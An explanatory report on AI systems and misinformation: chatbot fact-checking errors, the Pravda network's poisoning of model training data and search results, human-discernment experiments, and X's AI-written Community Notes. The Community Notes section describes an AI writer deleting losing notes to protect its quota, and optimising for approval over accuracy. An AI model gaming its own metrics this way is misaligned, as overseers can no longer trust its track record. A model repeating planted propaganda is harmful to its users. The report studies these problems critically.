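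One possible reason is that governments control much of the material in some languages. A study in *Nature*, cited by NPR, found that models described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. But chatbots can also help people find corrections written in other languages. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, Bothell, found cases where the only debunking of a conspiracy theory was in Turkish and a chatbot showed it to him.

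Many of the errors on Full Fact's list involved images and videos. To check a video, a tool may have to work out whether AI made it, where and when it was filmed, and whether the caption matches. Grok and ChatGPT misidentified a video of a fire in Glasgow as footage from Tel Aviv. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and ChatGPT treated an AI-made picture of Earth as a real photograph from NASA's Artemis II mission.

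Both Gemini models still called that picture real after Full Fact had published an article about it. A written fact-check helps only if the tool recognises that it is about the same picture. Google's image search had a similar weakness in 2025. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) reports that the search tool's AI summaries misjudged at least ten misleading video clips that Full Fact had already checked.

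Claims that depend on values or wording are hard to judge in another way, because the right answer may not be "true" or "false". In the voting study, five of the six models failed to refute a loaded question about "ballot harvesting" (a hostile term for collecting other people's postal ballots) in North Carolina. Muse Spark gave ambiguous answers to 22% of the loaded questions in English, and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18%.

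The study treats these answers as weaker than a refutation, which is sometimes unfair. "Voting machines are insecure" may mean that a skilled attacker with enough time could break into one, which is likely, or that someone has changed an election result this way, which needs evidence. A tool that separates the two meanings will seem to hedge, but it may be giving the most accurate answer.

### How the Pravda network gets into AI answers

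In 2024, by NewsGuard's count, the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network of websites published 3.6 million articles promoting 207 false claims, an average of more than 17,000 articles per claim.

The articles can also enter a model's training data when an AI company's software collects text from the web, and the model may learn to repeat their claims. Schroeder and colleagues call this "LLM grooming" and expect models to absorb the false stories each time companies retrain them. A claim absorbed this way comes without a link that might warn the reader, and blocking the website afterwards doesn't remove the claim from the model. But the operator has to wait for the next model, and the company can filter the data before training.

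Live search can spread the network's claims faster than training data does. When a chatbot looks up a new story, it can find the network's pages and repeat them, perhaps on the day they appear, even if its training data were clean. The reader can at least see the source, and the company can block it, but blocking has limits. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped citing Pravda websites but then cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network.

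So far, search may be the more important route. False answers in NewsGuard's audits nearly doubled during the year chatbots began searching the web for news. The models changed in other ways too, so a better test would ask the same model the same questions with search on and off.

Researchers disagree about why chatbots repeat this material. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) emphasises targeting. It describes the network as designed to infect AI models, and reports that ten chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time, a figure that includes non-answers.

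The other explanation is that chatbots repeat propaganda when they can find little else, a gap researchers call a data void. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, whose working paper NPR describes, found that AI tools make more errors where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and others also found that fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers.

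The monastery story suggests that chatbots often don't repeat the network's claims when good reporting is easy to find, so flooding the web may not be enough to make them do so. De la Fuente and colleagues also found no sign in the models' citations that anyone had successfully manipulated the training data. But this is weak evidence about training, because models don't cite what they learned there, and American elections are among the best-covered subjects in the world.

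Scarcity probably explains more of the errors, although an operator can choose a subject because nobody else has covered it. The voter guides show that scarcity can cause errors without any propagandist. Many of the guides' mistakes came from websites that also seemed to be AI-written, and nothing suggests that a government was behind those sites.

Blocking the Pravda sites helps if they are the main problem, but if the problem is that no good source covers the subject, another bad source can take their place until one does. In Marlow Bay, the firm wouldn't need 17,000 articles, because at noon on Monday Marlow Bay Today might be the only site that mentions a lead test in March. A chatbot that searched for the test might find nothing else to cite.

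## Whether people judge better with AI help

A chatbot that can find only Marlow Bay Today will mislead Omar, but one that finds the laboratory's record may not help him either. He may ignore its answer because he thinks the city is lying. He may get so used to good answers that he later accepts a wrong one. Or, after seeing many warnings, he may decide that everything online is false and ignore a real notice from the waterworks to boil water.

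Tests of a tool's accuracy can't detect any of these problems. Researchers have to give people the tool and measure what they believe with and without it.

### Discernment and general suspicion

Discernment is how much more a person believes true claims than false ones. Researchers often calculate it as the percentage of true headlines a person believes minus the percentage of false ones. Suppose Dana believes 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, so her discernment is 30 points. Two tools might change her beliefs like this:

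| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a tool that makes her doubt everything | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| With a tool that helps her tell them apart | 70% | 20% | 50 points |

Both tools halve her belief in false headlines, but the first does so only by making her more suspicious of all headlines. In a feed of 900 true posts and 100 false ones, the first tool would stop her believing 20 false posts and 180 true ones. The two tools would score the same in a study that tested only false headlines.

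### ChatGPT as a fact-checker in 2023

The best-known experiment on AI fact-checks and discernment used a model that is now long out of date. In March 2023 DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether 40 real headlines about American politics were likely to be true. Half were true, and half favoured each party. This is how the model judged them:

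| | Judged true | Unsure | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

It identified 90% of the false headlines but confirmed only 15% of the true ones.

The researchers showed the headlines to 2,159 Americans. About half said whether they believed each one, and the rest said whether they would share it. Some people saw only the headlines, some saw ChatGPT's answer below each headline, and some could click to see it. In 2024, at reviewers' request, the researchers added a group who saw fact-checks written by a human.

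ChatGPT's answers didn't improve people's discernment between true and false headlines. Discernment was 4.5 points lower among people who had to see the answers than among those who saw only headlines, with a plausible range from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 0.9. It was almost unchanged among people who could choose whether to see the answers. The answers also didn't make people better at choosing what to share.

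The model's errors affected what people believed. Belief in the four true headlines it judged false was 12.8 points lower than without its answers, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about was 9.1 points higher. Its correct verdicts on the other 18 false headlines made no clear difference. The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points for belief and 9 points for sharing.

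### What a better model would change

Those six headlines account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point loss. The 12.8-point drop on four of the 20 true headlines lowered average belief in true headlines by about 2.6 points, and the 9.1-point rise on two of the 20 false ones raised average belief in false headlines by about 0.9. Without these effects, discernment would have been about the same as with no help from the model.

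The model would probably have needed to confirm many more true headlines to improve discernment. The human checks helped mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, which accounted for 15.6 points of their 18-point benefit. A current model with web search could probably confirm most headlines of this kind, so the same experiment would probably find a benefit today.

The 18 points are a rough guide to how large that benefit could be. The human checks were always right, began with a plain verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation. The researchers told people when an answer came from ChatGPT, but not that a human had written the other checks. Some of the difference between the human checks and ChatGPT's answers may therefore be due to wording or attitudes to AI.

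Even a much better model will sometimes give uncertain answers, as it would at noon in Marlow Bay. In this experiment, uncertain answers made false headlines more believable. That finding rests on only two headlines, and ChatGPT's uncertain answers often included phrases such as "It is possible that". Dana might react differently to "The city has published no March results, and this page doesn't name a laboratory." An experiment could easily test whether such wording avoids the problem.

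### Labels that are always right

Ofcom's trial shows what happens when a tool makes no mistakes. The researchers used false posts that human fact-checkers had already identified, and credited the labels on some of them to AI, although no AI system had checked the posts. Three of the 11 interventions involved AI. One used the AI label alone, one combined it with the quiz, and one combined it with the quiz and a reminder of the quiz's lessons halfway through the feed.

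Participants who always followed the AI label would have judged all five false posts correctly, and they earned six pence for each correct answer. Yet the label helped less than the quiz, so many people must have ignored or distrusted it. That was reasonable, because they couldn't know it was always right.

Combining the quiz, the reminder and a label credited to human fact-checkers worked best, raising the accuracy score on false posts by 18.6%, though other combinations had similar effects. The score also rises with confidence in correct answers, so this doesn't mean that 18.6% more answers were right.

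None of the interventions made people significantly worse at judging true posts, so the improvement didn't come just from people growing more suspicious of all posts. But the labels never appeared on true posts, so this result doesn't show what happens when a true post is wrongly labeled. In DeVerna's experiment, wrong verdicts on true headlines caused much of the harm.

The source named on a fact-check label can also affect engagement. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, Hegemann (2025) showed made-up posts to 1,450 Republicans, 1,209 of whom were included in the main analysis. The posts endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of which were false. Labels crediting AI reduced engagement with false posts more than any other kind of label, while labels crediting independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect. Hegemann suggests that Republicans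 may consider AI less biased.

Taken together, the different labels had a small effect, lowering engagement by 1.8 percentage points from 57.5%, or about 18 fewer responses for every 1,000 posts seen. The study measured reactions, reposts and comments, not belief. Someone may like a post they doubt because they support Trump, or believe a post without responding to it. Hegemann notes that a 2020 study found the opposite effect, with AI labels making Republicans more likely to share false information, so the result may depend on what people think of AI at the time.

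### Conversations about conspiracy theories

The most encouraging evidence comes from longer conversations with AI. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and what had convinced them. An LLM, GPT-4 Turbo, summarised the theory, and each person rated the summary from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then gave evidence against that person's reasons over three rounds of conversation, and the person rated the summary again. A control group chatted with the model about an unrelated topic.

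Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. At that rate, a person who started at 80 would fall to 64, still on the "true" side of the scale. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered fell too.

In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, warned readers about problems in its data. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the paper and its analysis code applied the rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues posted corrected data. The number of participants in the main analysis fell from 2,190 to 2,044, but the drop in belief was still about 20%.

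The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the effect in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Nyhan also co-wrote the *Nature* review arguing that fears about misinformation are exaggerated.

The original team's newer experiments found somewhat smaller effects. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), belief started at about 80 in both experiments. It fell by 10.9 points (roughly 14%) after conversations with GPT-4 and by 14.6 points (roughly 18%) after conversations with GPT-5.2. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, the control group's belief fell by 1.4 points. Of the people who had leaned towards believing their theory, 23% leaned against it after talking to GPT-5.2, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

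The method has also worked on more specific beliefs. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested it on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, and those who believed most strongly changed their views the most. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes a lasting reduction in such beliefs, in a study supported by the ADL, a group that campaigns against antisemitism. These beliefs are old and plenty of evidence against them is online, so new rumours are a harder test. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can also counter theories that are still emerging.

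### Why the conversations work

*Just the Facts* tested several explanations for the drop in belief by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The drop didn't clearly shrink when the researchers warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, or made the AI's replies half as long. When they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points, about a third of the usual drop. The experiment could reliably detect only large differences, so the other features may still matter a little.

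This helps answer the objection that the chatbot may have reduced belief in conspiracy theories by making people doubt everything, which would not improve discernment. If people were simply giving in to a sceptical chatbot, the version without evidence should have worked about as well.

People also don't seem to be deferring to a machine they assume is neutral. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 955 people, found that the effect persisted when people thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, concludes that the chatbot succeeds despite people knowing it is AI. In pooled data from three experiments, people with more trust in AI changed their minds a little more, but belief also fell by 10.7 points among those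 with fairly low trust.

If evidence is what persuades people, it matters whether that evidence is true. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims in the 2024 study true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. But *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models could also raise belief in conspiracy theories when told to argue for them.

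### What people can do without the tool

A tool can improve someone's judgement of one post without teaching them to judge the next. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 80 people discuss news pictures and headlines with an AI system. Their accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% on the items they discussed, but returned to 60% when they judged new items without the AI.

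The same MIT Media Lab group then followed 67 people for four weeks in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025). In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, people judged four news items alone, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. Then they judged new items without help.

With the chatbot, people's accuracy was 21 percentage points higher on average. But on the new items at the end of each session, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of this drop came from people mistaking fake items for real ones. People also agreed with the chatbot more often over the month, which is consistent with relying on it too much.

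The 15.3-point drop comes from tests that people took just after using the chatbot. In tests at the start of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot that day, accuracy fell by 6.8 points over the month, with a plausible range from a fall of 15.3 to a gain of 1.7. The study therefore doesn't clearly show that people brought weaker skills to the later sessions. The researchers suggest that the larger drop may partly reflect short-term dependence on the AI, or tiredness.

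There was also no comparison group that did the same tasks without AI, so people may have just been bored by the third session. Each person judged only about four new items per test, so a drop of 15.3 points means roughly 0.6 more mistakes per person. The reported statistics imply a plausible range of about 7 to 24 points for this drop. That overlaps so much with the range for the tests before AI use that the two drops may not really differ.

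The 21-point benefit is uncertain too. The researchers had removed six of their 55 items because the chatbot misjudged them, so people never saw its errors on those items. A chatbot that sometimes got items wrong would probably have helped less.

A study from the Technical University of Munich seems more hopeful. In *Beyond AI*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 31 people to assess climate-related posts without an LLM, then with one, then without again. People became more sceptical with the LLM's help and stayed cautious afterwards. Their reasoning also improved, and some of the gains lasted.

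This doesn't contradict the MIT result, because people can become more cautious without becoming more accurate. If they doubt true posts as much as false ones, they are like Dana with the first tool. Better reasoning is a more promising sign, but the study had only 31 people, so a few unusual participants could noticeably change the average.

Neither study is large enough to show that AI help generally weakens or strengthens people's judgement. In both of the MIT group's studies, people improved a lot on the items they discussed, but the improvement did not carry over to new ones. A larger experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning some people to do the same tasks for a month without AI.

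Losing some skill may be a problem because the tool won't always be available or have an answer. People hear rumours at work and at dinner, and the tool may have no information about a new local claim. Dana would then have to notice for herself that the page doesn't name a laboratory.

### What each design asks of the reader

A verdict suits a feed, where people spend a few seconds on each post, because readers only have to notice it. But it gives them little chance to catch a mistake, and it may persuade less than a conversation. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, AI conversations reduced Republicans' confidence in their election claims more than a simple statement that the claim was incorrect did.

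In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), Gong, Liu and colleagues tested AI explanations of claims about Covid-19 and politics. One kind of explanation discussed a claim's wording, and another its social context, such as who was sharing it. People detected misinformation better when the two explanations agreed. When the explanations conflicted, people did no better than with no explanation. Some took the conflict as a reason to look for more evidence, while others used it to support what they already believed.

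A conversation takes much more effort. In the standard version tested in *Just the Facts*, the model wrote about 1,200 words to each person. A single message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. That result is useful for designing notes in a feed, but the message answered reasons the person had just typed in, while whoever writes a note under a post has to guess why readers believe it.

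Conversation can also make people trust a chatbot too much. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was "ridiculously wrong". Giving people a way to verify the information made them more sceptical.

MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* reports that people tended to spot fakes better on their own afterwards when the chatbot had guided them with focused questions, which left them some of the work, and worse when it had given the answer immediately. The evidence is weak. The researchers looked at 21 kinds of conversational move, which makes chance findings likely, and the result for guiding questions compares 40 cases that had them with only eight that didn't. People who were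 asked these questions had also been better at spotting fakes before they used the AI, so the questions may not have caused the difference.

Ofcom's quiz is better evidence for having people judge posts themselves, because researchers assigned it at random. People judged sample posts and got immediate feedback, with tips on what to look for. An AI tool could offer similar practice, perhaps using the previous day's rumours, but the trial didn't test that. It also measured judgement soon after the quiz, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

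### Who asks for help

When AI help is optional, readers have to decide when they need it. In one part of DeVerna's experiment, people could click to see ChatGPT's answers. About half opened nearly all of them, averaging 36.7 out of 40, while the rest averaged 7.5.

People who chose to see ChatGPT's answers were 29 percentage points more likely than those who didn't to believe the false headlines that it had correctly judged false. They were also more willing to share every category of headline, true or false. Since people chose whether to look, this doesn't show that the answers misled them. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that many had already made up their minds and wanted to confirm their view or see whether the AI was wrong. The help did reach people who believed false headlines, but many of them didn't take the advice.

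People who most need a correction may be the least inclined to accept it from AI. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) asked Americans to check climate claims with ChatGPT. People found the answers more credible if they already accepted the scientific consensus, followed climate change closely, were familiar with ChatGPT or were younger. In another experiment, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting misconceptions about economics when people perceived it as politically biased.

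The conspiracy experiments show that a chatbot can persuade even people who distrust AI, but these people paid attention because they were in a study. Even in that setting, 5% of people left during the full conversation with GPT-5.2, compared with under 1% of those who got a single message. More people would probably leave outside a study, and many would never start. Omar is more likely to read two sentences under the post about his water than to spend ten minutes arguing with a chatbot about it.

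## AI-written notes that users must approve

The two sentences under Omar's post could come from X's Community Notes. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to write these notes, but they can't approve them. X shows a note to everyone only if enough human raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

This is the largest system in use where AI checks claims and people approve the results. By June 2025, about 1.15 million people had rated 1.9 million notes. TikTok and Meta now use the same core algorithm, and Meta has dropped its paid fact-checkers in the United States.

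### How the scoring works

Contributors rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). If X simply averaged the ratings, whichever political side had more raters would win, so its software tries to separate how good a note is from whose side it is on. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the formula it uses to predict each rating:

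rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is a general average, i_u is the rater's leniency, i_n is the note's helpfulness, f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's viewpoint. The software estimates these values from the ratings alone, choosing the ones that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings. Its estimates of people's viewpoints therefore depend on who tends to agree with whom. On X, these viewpoints closely match left and right in politics, with negative numbers for the left.

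The basic rule is that X shows a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5.

In this invented example, the waterworks has published its results, and two people write notes under the Marlow Bay post. Note A reads "The challenger's friends are lying to scare you again. The water passed." Note B gives the measured lead level and the legal limit, and links to the record. A hundred people rate both notes, 90 with a viewpoint of −1 and 10 with +1.

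| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the 90 | 90 | 81 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the 10 | 0 | 9 |
| All "helpful" ratings | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Estimated helpfulness | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Estimated viewpoint | −0.5 | 0 |
| Result | Not shown | Shown |

In a simple vote, the notes would tie. The scores here assume a general average of 0.17 and a leniency of 0.25 for every rater, which are typical values in Truong's simulations of X and add up to 0.42. Note A's average rating is 1 on one side and 0 on the other, so its helpfulness i_n and viewpoint f_n must satisfy 0.42 + i_n − f_n = 1 and 0.42 + i_n + f_n = 0. This gives a helpfulness of 0.08 and a viewpoint of −0.5. Note B averages 0.9 on both sides, so its viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.9 − 0.42, or 0.48.

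The real calculation also pulls every estimate towards zero, and a note needs many ratings to overcome this. In practice, X needs at least ten ratings to show a note and five to reject one. Most notes never get a clear result and stay in a category called "needs more ratings", where only contributors see them. According to figures that Truong and colleagues cite, X had shown 8.3% of all notes by January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours.

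### How an AI writer gets in

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the system for AI writers in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They all work for SpaceXAI, which runs Community Notes, so they are reporting on their own product. However, the company publishes the notes, the ratings and much of the code, so outsiders can check many of the paper's figures.

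Anyone can apply to run an AI writer. X supplies it with posts that users seem to want checked. Users can ask for a note directly, and X also counts indirect signals, such as someone asking Grok whether a post is true. The posts arrive in four feeds:

| Feed | Posts a day | Signal needed | Typical age of a post | Share of posts with an approved human note that the feed covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
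| Small | 428 | Several requests, strongest demand | 10 hours | 24% |
| Large | 2,308 | Several requests | 10 hours | 53% |
| XL | 6,489 | One request | 9 hours | 70% |
| XXL | 24,389 | One indirect signal | 3 hours | 73% |

A new writer gets only the small feed, where posts are the most likely to deserve a note but arrive late. It can use the larger feeds once it has built a good record.

A new AI writer must pass three tests on its 50 most recent trial notes before raters see its notes. At least 95% of the trial notes must have working links, and software must classify at least 98% as free of abuse. The third test uses a model that predicts whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the trial notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that X has shown, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

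None of these tests checks whether a note is true. The links have to open, but the linked pages could be about something else. Of 65 accounts that started the process, 32 published notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active when the paper was written.

After that, the number of notes a writer may submit depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes shown − notes rated not helpful) ÷ all notes, including undecided ones

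A writer with 24 notes shown, 4 rated not helpful and 72 undecided has a hit rate of 20%, which allows the maximum of 500 notes a day. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 a day, and 5% allows 15. When calculating the rate, X mostly leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers aren't penalized for choosing obscure posts. If raters reject eight of a writer's last ten decided notes, the writer's limit drops to two a day.

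These rules are stricter than those for human writers. Among human-written notes with enough ratings, X shows 10.4% and raters reject 9.0%, for a hit rate (shown minus rejected) of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could submit about five notes a day.

### How X's own writer works

The most productive AI writer is the company's own, the Community Writer. It uses the same feeds and quotas as other AI writers.

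A first model predicts which posts will end up with an approved note and drops most of the rest. Two versions of Grok then research each remaining post on the web and on X. One has had extra training on what raters have found helpful. Each version can write up to three drafts or mark the post as needing no note, and another model picks each version's best draft.

The drafts then go through several filters. One predicts whether raters will approve the note. Another compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures, to avoid repeating mistakes. A third examines screenshots of the post and the cited pages. For example, if a note describes a picture as old, the source must contain the same picture.

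Few posts end up with an approved note. In June 2026, 682,889 posts entered the XXL feed. The first model kept 116,649 of them. The Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 and submitted notes on 8,981, and users approved the notes on 946.

The Community Writer also deletes weak notes after submitting them. Every minute it checks the new ratings, including how they divide by viewpoint, and estimates whether the note could still succeed. It usually waits for five ratings but can delete a note after three if the model predicts failure with very high confidence. This saves raters from spending time on a note that will probably fail.

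Deleting a note before raters reject it also protects the writer's quota, because a rejected note is subtracted from the number shown and still counts in the total, while a deleted note only counts in the total. Suppose X shows 14 of a writer's 100 notes and raters are about to reject four others. If the writer leaves those four up, its hit rate will be 10% and its limit 50 notes a day. If it deletes them first, its hit rate will be 14% and its limit 170. The risk is that three early raters can cause the writer to delete a note that later raters would have approved.

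### The results for June 2026

Miller and colleagues froze the system for four weeks, from 2 to 29 June 2026, and measured the Community Writer's share of activity on Community Notes:

| Share of | Community Writer | All other writers, human and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 41% | 59% |
| Notes that X showed | 52% | 48% |
| Ratings that contributors gave | 22% | 78% |

Its notes were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to be shown as everyone else's (52 ÷ 41, compared with 48 ÷ 59). It also produced almost four times as many approved notes per rating. Some of that efficiency comes from the deletions, since a note deleted after three ratings doesn't collect any more.

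Independent counts also found that AI note writing had grown quickly. Soon after the system opened, Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of the notes visible to the public each day. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 27 enrolled AI accounts in the seven months to March 2026. By May, the news site Indicator reported that eight bots wrote half of the notes, and worried that power was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". In June, by Miller's figures, the company itself was writing more than half of the notes that X showed.

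It is harder to say how many of these notes would have existed anyway. The number of notes X showed each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, but other things also changed that year. Of the posts with an approved note in June, 42% had no human note, even an unsuccessful one. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI's note and were content with it. Some probably were, but others may never have seen the post, or may have stopped writing notes because an AI usually wrote one first.

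Human writers still matter a lot. On 30% of posts with an approved note, no AI had proposed one. Miller and colleagues say that human notes often do well on subjects that move fast or require nuance.

### An independent comparison with human notes

The best outside test is *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), in which two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built their own AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

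People of all political leanings rated the AI notes more highly on average:

| Average share of "helpful" ratings | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters | 80% | 68% |
| Neutral raters | 90% | 77% |
| Right-leaning raters | 73% | 67% |

Yet X showed only 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones.

Li and Bakker think the explanation is timing. Human contributors can write a note as soon as they see a post, but an AI writer has to wait until users have flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes have longer to collect ratings. The typical human note had 51 ratings, and the typical AI note had 22. Since the scoring system pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, a good note that arrives late can fail because too few people have rated it.

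To deal with this, they kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a given post, so that the same people judged its AI and human notes. They then ran X's scoring again. The AI notes had an average helpfulness of 0.21, compared with 0.18 for the human notes. They were also slightly more likely to qualify for display, at 2.40% against 1.89%, but that difference could easily be chance. Both percentages are low because the method throws away most of the ratings (only 13,721 remained).

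The common-rater analysis compares ratings of AI and human notes from the same people, but it can't show which notes they read first. Someone who has just learned the facts from a human note may find a later AI note redundant, or easier to believe.

Other checks in the paper make the AI's lead look small. When an AI note and a human note on the same post appeared within an hour of each other, X showed about 22% of the AI notes and 23% of the human ones. When Li and Bakker compared X's original scores post by post, giving each post equal weight, the AI note scored higher 46% of the time. This comparison doesn't account for timing, but it offers little evidence that the AI notes were far better.

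Raters praised the AI notes more often than human notes for good sources and neutral language. But in about a quarter of the less favourable ratings, they called the note incorrect, whether a person or the AI had written it. The AI's most distinctive fault was writing unnecessary notes, which raters cited in 37% of its less favourable ratings, compared with 26% for human notes. It often took jokes and opinions literally.

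### What a note does to sharing

Two large studies measured what happens to a post once X attaches a note. Both used data from before AI writers existed.

In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues followed 40,078 posts on X from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received a visible note. They compared each of these with a group of posts whose proposed notes X never showed, weighted to match its earlier views, likes and reposts. After the notes appeared, the posts gained 46.1% fewer reposts, 44.1% fewer likes and 13.5% fewer views than their comparison groups.

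Over a post's whole life, however, notes reduced reposts by only 11.6%. The average post would have had about 2,234 reposts without a note, and roughly 1,670 of them came before the note appeared. The note prevented 259 of the remaining 560 or so.

In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in a bigger and slightly later set of posts. They matched posts with visible notes to similar posts without them, and compared how reposting changed in each group. Notes cut reposts made after the note appeared by 61.2%, but total reposts by only 14.9%. The effect was much the same for left-leaning and right-leaning users, but weaker for political posts and for posts by influential accounts.

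Notes also lead people to delete their posts. Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above the 0.4 threshold with posts whose notes scored just below it. X showed only the notes above the threshold, but the two groups of posts should otherwise be very similar. The odds of deletion were 94.3% higher for posts whose notes were shown. For example, if 5% of people would have deleted their posts without a visible note, about 9% would delete them with one.

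Notes reduce reposts much less when they appear late. In Chuai's data, the typical note appeared 18 hours after the post, while half of a post's reposts came within about six hours. The researchers estimate that total reposts would have fallen by 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after the post. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes attached within 12 hours reduced total reposts by 24.9%, and those attached after 47 hours reduced them by 0.1%.

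AI writers can remove only part of this delay. On posts where the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note that stayed up, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. Raters then have to approve the note, and Li and Bakker's successful notes typically took more than seven hours to be approved. A note written three hours after a post might appear around the tenth hour instead of the eighteenth, but more than half of the reposts would already have happened.

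Neither study measured belief. People may stop reposting a claim because they no longer believe it, or because they don't want to be seen sharing it with a correction underneath.

### Approved notes and true notes

X's formula estimates whether people with different viewpoints find a note helpful. Their agreement is often a good sign that the note is right, but the formula does not measure accuracy itself.

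Suppose someone adds a third note in Marlow Bay: "No need to worry. If there is lead in your water, boiling removes it." This is false, because boiling kills germs but doesn't remove lead. Supporters of both candidates might well find the note helpful anyway, and X would then show it. Although bridging protects against errors that one side wants to believe, it doesn't protect against those that both sides share.

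The evidence on accuracy is encouraging but narrow. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of the Covid-19 vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate. People wrote those notes, on a subject with plenty of good sources. Miller's evaluation and Li and Bakker's both measured approval, so neither shows how many approved AI notes were true.

This matters more for AI writers than for human ones, because X rewards them so directly for approval. The Community Writer uses predicted approval to choose posts and filter its drafts, learns from notes that raters liked, and deletes notes that are losing approval. This process should make notes more accurate when raters can easily recognise errors. But few raters will read a 40-page report to see whether it supports a note, and when errors are that hard to spot, a writer could learn that a calm tone and a link to Reuters are enough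 to win approval.

The screenshot filter is a partial safeguard, since it checks the sources for posts with pictures or videos. A better safeguard would be to have experts check a random sample of approved notes every month, and to base the quota partly on the result.

Choosing posts by predicted approval also affects which falsehoods get an answer. The XXL feed covers 73.4% of the posts on which human writers won approval, but only 55.8% are left after the Community Writer's first model makes its selection. The model also tends to drop posts that few people have seen, because they are unlikely to attract ten raters, so it could easily drop a rumour about one town's water.

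### Too few raters, and the wrong ones

AI can write as many notes as X allows, but people still have to rate them. In June 2026, 54% of the undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, so they had practically no chance of being shown, however good they were.

X's other experiment with AI notes, Collaborative Notes, has suffered badly from this. Since February 2026, Grok has written drafts to which contributors suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May. The suggestions improved the notes, especially when they challenged a draft's main claim. Yet only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached the public, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI writers and 9.0% of human notes. X treats each revision as a new note, so the 1.8% figure may be misleadingly low.

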